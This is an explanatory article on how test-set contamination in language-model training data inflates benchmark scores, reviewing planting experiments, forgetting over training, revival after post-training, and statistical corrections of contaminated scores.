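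Outsiders seldom have two versions of a model that differ only in how much they were trained on the task, but they can compare a model with its predecessor on both the private test and the transfer test. If the successor gains 15 points on the teachers' questions and 3 on geometry, while other developers' new models gain about 8 on each, narrow preparation is a likely explanation. For log-loss on a company's private code, the transfer test could use unpublished code from other companies or in other programming languages.

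## How far overlap raises scores: experiments that plant it

Comparing a model with its predecessor can suggest that narrow preparation raised a score, but the two models usually differ in many other ways. Even a search that finds every copied question in the training data doesn't show how much the copies mattered. Planted contamination can show this, at least for the models in the experiment. Researchers put test items into the training data in known numbers and train an otherwise identical model without them:

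effect of k copies = score with k copies − score with none

The cleanest design is to train a separate model for each number of copies of the test questions, but this takes a lot of compute. Researchers can use less by training a single model, planting some questions in its training data more often than others, and comparing its scores on these with its scores on questions they left out. This comparison requires the groups of questions to be equally hard. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) avoids this requirement by training two versions of each model on opposite halves of the test, so that each question is in the training data of only one version.

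Singh tested models on new programming tasks with four possible answers, where only the planted training examples showed which answer was right. Fine-tuning on each item's answer 64 times raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B by 3.2 to 10.7 points from the 25% expected from guessing. The gain persisted when Singh reworded the tasks. But its size depends on the set-up, because Singh trained a small add-on to each model and then scaled down the add-on's influence.

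### Up to 3,162 copies of MATH

For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text, at 20 tokens per parameter. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set to the training data. The test set has 5,000 problems with written solutions, about 1.4 million tokens in all. Each model then had to write a solution to every problem.

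With 10 copies or fewer, the models did about as well as clean ones, which solved almost nothing. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. They fell back to almost zero when the problems had new wording or new numbers, which shows that the models had learned no mathematics. Comparing scores on original and altered questions would therefore have exposed this contamination. But contamination can also raise larger models' scores on reworded questions, as it did for Singh's.

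A hundred copies made up 2% of the largest model's training data, which was about 6.9 billion tokens, and about 21% of the smallest model's. It would take more than 200,000 copies to make up 2% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, so we can infer little about commercial models from the threshold of 100.

### A loss below the floor

Log-loss on the test solutions fell well before the scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve for each number of copies:

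L = E + K × C^(−α)

C is the computation used in training, and K and α set how quickly the loss falls. E is the floor, the loss that the curve approaches as computation grows without limit. The floor exists because part of any new text is unpredictable. After "A library fills", even a perfect model can't predict whether the next word will be "7" or "9", unless it has memorised the question.

The fitted floor on the loss was 3.594 with no copies and 0.035 with 316 copies. With one copy, almost all the models already had a loss below 3.594. If the fitted curve for clean training is right, no amount of computation on clean text could lower the loss as far as one copy did in those models.

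That assumption is very uncertain. Each curve fits three quantities to at most five models, whose computation spans only a hundredfold range. A floor of 3.594 also means a perplexity of about 36, which seems far too high to be the limit for mathematical text. A much larger model, or one trained on more mathematics, would probably get well below it without any copies. The comparison between the small models is sound, but the claim about unlimited computation is an extrapolation.

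The result still matters for tests on private code. If a company's private files had appeared just once in the training data, the loss on those files might fall while its models' benchmark scores stayed the same.

### Temperature and the length of the answer

When a model has to write out a memorised solution, random token choices can easily disrupt it. At a sampling temperature of 0, a model always chooses its most probable next token. At 1, it samples tokens according to their probabilities, so it occasionally picks an unlikely one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on 10 copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Below about 0.56, temperature made little difference.

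Accuracy fell most on long answers. With 316 copies, the same change in temperature lowered the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. A model that recites an answer has to get every token right. If it gets each one right with probability 0.99, it completes 100 tokens with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%, but 400 tokens with probability 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 2%.

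In practice a recitation often gets easier as it goes on, because the model has more of the memorised text in front of it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss on the t-th token as

L(t) = E + A × t^(−α)

where E is now the part of the loss that remains however long the recitation runs. Suppose E is 0 and A is 0.1. With α = 0.5, the chance of completing the solution is about 17% at 100 tokens and 2% at 400. With α = 1.5, it is about 83% at either length, since the later tokens are almost certain. A higher temperature acts roughly like a lower α, so it can turn a solid recitation into a fragile one.

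An evaluator could run a model at both temperatures and look for an unusual drop on long answers. A model that can do the mathematics should lose less, because it can reach the answer in many ways. But the models in this study could hardly do any mathematics, so the size of a normal drop is unknown. The evaluator would need new problems of similar length and difficulty for comparison.

### How contamination fades

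Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They planted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks between 4 and 144 times and kept 10,000 others out. These are the results for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the "Chinchilla" scaling law recommends for a fixed amount of computation:

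| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Planted multiple-choice questions appear to raise scores more than planted MATH problems do, even when they make up a smaller share of the training data. Four copies of 10,000 questions take about 2 million tokens, or 0.013% of the 774-million-parameter model's data, and they raised its accuracy by almost 16 points. Ten copies of MATH made up 0.2% of the data for Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model and hardly changed its score. The kind of test probably explains much of the difference, since a multiple-choice question requires only a slight preference for the right option, while a MATH solution requires a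 long run of correct tokens.

The advantage from planted questions shrank when Bordt and colleagues trained on more data. With 12 copies of each planted question, the smallest model had an advantage of 18 points on those questions at 40 tokens per parameter, but no reliable advantage at 300. They also planted all the copies early and then continued training on new text. After another 100 tokens per parameter, the advantage had disappeared even on questions with 144 copies. *Train Once, Answer All* replicated both the effect of repetition and the forgetting with an OLMo 2 model.

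A larger test started from a partly trained OLMo-7B. Training it on four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points, but 87% of this gain disappeared over the next 13% of the remaining training. About 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA.

One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. The share of an old update that survives is

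w = Π (1 − γλ)

where γ is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and the product runs over all later steps. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% survives after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues estimate in this way that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the first 10% of its training data by the end. In their experiments, models forgot even faster than the formula predicts. But the estimate assumes a weight decay of 0.1 for Llama, and early text can also influence a model indirectly, by changing what it learns later.

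### Capacity and dose

Contamination can thus dominate a score or leave no trace in it. *The Contamination Paradox* proposes that two things decide which happens. One is capacity, the number of parameters available for memorising. The other is incentive, meaning how much memorising the test would reduce the training loss. The incentive depends on the dose:

dose = copies × tokens in the test/total training tokens

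If the model with 344 million parameters were trained on 16 times as much text, the dose from 100 copies of MATH would fall from 2% to about 0.13%. Schaeffer and colleagues saw this kind of dilution when extra new text lowered the loss on MATH for clean models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones. Dose therefore explains most of the apparent conflict between the two studies, but it is less clear that dose explains what happens in a commercial model.

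The first difficulty is model size, because larger models have more capacity to memorise but usually also train on more text. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, adding planted text to the training data of one model in each pair. The larger models memorised text after fewer copies, and a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks when an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Training on 500 billion tokens weakened the effect. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025), planted translations inflated the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model 2.5 times as much as those of a 1-billion-parameter model. These results are consistent with capacity strengthening the effect of overlap and additional training text weakening it, but they don't show which matters more at hundreds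 of billions of parameters.

A rough extrapolation from Bordt and colleagues' experiments suggests that the largest model in a family may remember the most. Their smallest model needed 100 tokens of new text per parameter to forget text it had seen 144 times. At that ratio, Llama 3 405B would need about 40 trillion tokens, but the Llama 3 models trained on about 15 trillion. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, so it had far more opportunity to forget.

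Larger models can usually answer more questions correctly without having memorised the answers, so memorisation raises their accuracy less. The experiments that planted overlap mostly used weak models, so nearly every memorised answer added to the score.

Timing is a more serious problem for an explanation based on the total dose. Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on the same dose of the same text, either planted in one quarter of training or spread throughout. The final model had not memorised text planted in the first quarter, but it had memorised text planted in the last quarter more strongly than text spread throughout.

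Contamination late in training matters because developers often save their best data, including practice problems, for the end. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares two late training runs of 100 billion tokens, one with benchmark material removed. Without this material, scores fell substantially on DROP, SQuAD and the mathematics set Minerva, but hardly moved on other benchmarks. Some of the fall may reflect lost practice, because the developers also removed the benchmarks' training questions, including more than 60,000 for DROP. *Gaperon* (2025) reports a smaller benefit than expected from deliberately training an 8-billion-parameter model on test sets at the end of training.

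Bordt and colleagues also found that copies raised scores most when they were spread evenly through training, and Kocyigit and colleagues found the same for translation. Kocyigit and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 325 tokens per parameter, well beyond the point at which Bordt and colleagues' small model had forgotten all the planted copies. Contamination still raised the larger model's score by up to about 9 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to a reference translation. A popular benchmark is likely to appear on many web pages, so its copies would be scattered through the training data too. Forgetting was also incomplete when Bordt and colleagues kept reusing the same 100 million tokens instead of adding new text.

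Model capacity and dose therefore give a good first estimate of how much overlap raises scores when the copies are scattered through one long pretraining run. A fuller account would give more weight to late copies and to regularly repeated ones, and treat multiple-choice tests separately from tests that require long answers.

### Traces that later training brings back

Contamination that seems to have faded in a base model may raise scores again after later training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens, planting five copies of GSM8K and MBPP in the first 2 billion. By the end, the contaminated models had almost no advantage over clean ones. They then trained both sets of models in the same way on uncontaminated practice problems. In nearly every case the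 contaminated model scored more than 2 points higher than the clean one, and in one case 4 points higher.

With 1,319 questions and scores near 50%, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of about 3.8 points if the two results are independent, so the consistent direction across models is better evidence than any single gap. The advantage appeared only on the contaminated tests after training on worked solutions, but after reinforcement learning a smaller advantage also appeared on related clean tests. Part of what the models gained from the copies may therefore have been useful skill.

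Further training can affect heavily and lightly contaminated models differently. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models further on MATH's training problems. This lowered the loss on the test problems for models whose earlier training included fewer than 10 copies of them and raised it for models with more, apparently because the new training overwrote memorised solutions. A developer that checks only the base model, or only the finished one, could therefore misjudge the effect of contamination.

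### Correcting a score by spiking the training data

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, use planted items to correct a score. The developer chooses some test items at random, plants them a known number of times before training, and keeps others out. After training, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run a detector such as Min-K%++ on both groups. Fit a curve that converts the detector's score s into c, the probability that an item is contaminated: c = 1/(1 + e^(−(as + b))). Only a and b have to be fitted.
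2. Use another language model's confidence in the right answer to estimate q, the probability that a clean version of the model would answer the item correctly.
3. Apply both to every item in the test and average the results.

The corrected score is

(1/n) Σ [c × q + (1 − c) × y]

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. The formula trusts the observed answer when an item looks clean and replaces it with a prediction when the item looks contaminated. A simpler version needs no q and just gives suspicious items less weight:

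Σ (1 − c) × y/Σ (1 − c)

Suppose a model answers 350 of 500 questions correctly, a score of 70%, and the detector finds 100 of them suspicious:

| | 100 suspicious questions | 400 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of contamination, c | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Correct answers | 90 | 260 |
| Predicted accuracy of a clean model, q | 50% | 65% |

The suspicious questions contribute 100 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 90 = 54 correct answers, and the others contribute 400 × 0.05 × 0.65 + 0.95 × 260 = 260. The corrected score is 314/500 = 62.8%, so contamination added an estimated 7.2 points. The simpler version gives 256/390 = 65.6%. It is higher because it largely discards the suspicious questions, which are harder than the rest.

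To see how well this works, Wei, Li and colleagues used a Hubble pair with 8 billion parameters, in which the clean model shows what the contaminated one should have scored. They drew tests of 500 questions, 30% of them contaminated. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on MMLU in percentage points:

| Method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Same, only easy items copied | Same, only hard items copied |
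|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Simpler version | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Full formula | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

When the copied items are a random selection, the full formula removes most of the error from heavy contamination. It doesn't reduce the error from light contamination, because the detector barely recognises items copied only once (an AUROC of 56%). If only easy items leaked, the correction distorts the score much more than the contamination does, since the model would have answered those items correctly anyway. A developer should check which kinds of questions appear to have leaked before adjusting a score.

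The comparison also included the way Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues choose a threshold. With one copy, its typical error was 7.4 points, four times the error with no correction. This supports the suspicion that their large estimates for Llama 1 were too high.

Fitting the detector's curve took only about 10 planted and clean items, while predicting q took several hundred. A developer with several hundred clean items could use them as a new test, so the simpler version may be more practical.

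The method assumes that the planted items resemble the accidental contamination, but the experiments covered only exact copies. The right correction also depends on the share of items that are contaminated. If a detector result is ten times as common among contaminated items as among clean ones, an item with that result is 91% likely to be contaminated when half of all items are, but only 9% likely when 1% are. A curve fitted on a balanced set would therefore overcorrect a nearly clean test unless the developer adjusted for the lower share.

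### What outsiders can do with the results

Only someone who controls training can plant text in the training data, but outsiders would benefit if developers planted harmless text and published a list of it. Wei, Li and colleagues found that a curve fitted on planted Wikipedia passages worked fairly well on other tests. When MMLU was heavily contaminated, this curve reduced the simpler version's typical error to 5.5 points, compared with 4.7 for a curve fitted on MMLU itself. The developers of Apertus, an open model, have already inserted marked text to study memorisation.

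From such a list, the teachers could learn the detection rate for, say, 1, 4 or 16 copies, which they could not learn from their 100 reserved questions. They could then estimate how many of their questions had leaked, without having to show any to the developer. They would still need access to the model's probabilities, and word problems may be easier or harder to detect than Wikipedia passages.

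Outsiders can also calibrate a test on small models that they contaminate themselves. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) does this for the gap between a model's scores on original and paraphrased questions, measured relative to a clean model's. This relative gap averaged 0.187 for models trained on the test set and −0.012 for models trained only on the legitimate training questions. Among models trained on the test set, it had a standard deviation of 0.146, so one model's gap is a poor measure of how heavily it was contaminated. The test did not detect models trained on the paraphrases, which had a gap of −0.091.

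For log-loss on private code, the developer has to run the experiment. OpenAI could plant 20 old files from its codebase in the next model's training data, once each, and compare the model's loss on them with its loss on 20 similar files that were left out. If one copy lowered the loss by 0.30, about half of the held-out code would need to have leaked once to explain a fall of 0.15. OpenAI could no longer use the planted files for testing, and the experiment would not measure the effect of public code that only resembles the private code. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train a second model without the similar public code.
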